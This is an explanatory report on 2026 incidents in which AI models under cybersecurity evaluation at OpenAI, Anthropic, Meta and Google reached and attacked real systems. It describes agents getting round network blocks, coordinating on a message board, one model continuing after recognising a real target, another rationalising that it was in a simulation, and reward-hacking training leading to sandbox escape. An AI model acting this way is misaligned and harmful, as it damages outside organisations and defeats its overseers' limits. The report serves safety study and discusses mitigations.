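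After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often models compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Preliminary results showed that a production harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold, but OpenAI's technical report names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another. OpenAI also found that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

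The effect is large, and a prompt about scope probably takes little effort to add. Evaluators could use one without switching the cyber classifiers back on, but it does not replace a security boundary. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have joined, and only one agent needed to share a working method on the message board.

### Anthropic's three incidents

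OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them led to break-ins at three organisations. The runs used environments from Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

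| Model | Runs | What happened | How the model responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of production data | It recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | It considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
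| An internal research model | 1 | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It eventually stopped |

Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then took the 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged, though this was weak evidence. It published the package, which stayed online for about an hour, and one of the systems that ran it belonged to a security company. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

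The security boundary in these cases existed only in the prompt. Anthropic had assumed the environment was sealed, and neither company noticed that it wasn't until the review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the break-ins either.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' behaviour. It still cited the operational failure, but added that the models had interpreted evidence to preserve a convenient belief and accepted harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second account fits the evidence better, because Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it was attacking a real system.

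Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision. It also wants prompts to give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making claims about the environment that may be false. In its own tests, a classifier now blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

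### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that an error by Meta's testing partner had given a model unintended internet access. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the partner was Irregular, which had also provided the environments in Anthropic's cases. Meta said the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to the Shepparton News.

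In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned how Meta authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* that Meta planned to publish more once it had established the facts. Meta's early statements contain too little detail about the task or the model's reasoning to show why the model attacked a real service.

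Google knew of its own cases in July but disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked in September, according to Willison (2026). In two of them, a Gemini model found credentials in a public repository and used them to enter protected systems. Google said it had not thought public disclosure necessary because its model did no harm and stopped each time it determined that it had entered a real company's systems. Willison also relays a report that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. If disclosure depends on each company's view of what counts as harm, there have probably been more cases than those published.

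### Faulty environments or faulty behaviour?

In Anthropic's and Meta's cases, the models reached real systems because their test environments were faulty. In a properly sealed sandbox, the same actions would probably have affected only simulated targets. Anthropic says Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

That explanation is less complete for OpenAI. Its network rules did block direct internet access, but the agents found new flaws to get around them. OpenAI made a design mistake by giving the agents a shared service that could reach the internet, but this would not have led to an intrusion if the agents had stopped when they were first blocked.

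Impossible tasks help explain why so many agents kept going. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. These two factors are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task has more reason to use all the time it gets.

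Anthropic's incidents partly fit the same pattern. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company after it had trouble reaching its simulated target, and the internal research model began scanning the internet when it could not reach its target. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every task is solvable. An impossible task is a fault in the environment, so the two explanations overlap.

But difficulty alone does not make a model attack someone. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part. Another agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which had much the same effect as a prompt injection, and the hesitant agent went ahead.

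Training probably contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI found that its research model had been rewarded for solving tasks by exploiting its surroundings, and that such probing increased during one of its training runs. Anthropic tested the connection directly by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Another language model simulated all the tool results, so the experiment shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not how often it would occur in real environments.

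Better training, solvable tasks and clear limits in the prompt should make such behaviour rarer. Testers still need a sealed environment, especially when evaluating a new model whose behaviour they do not yet know.
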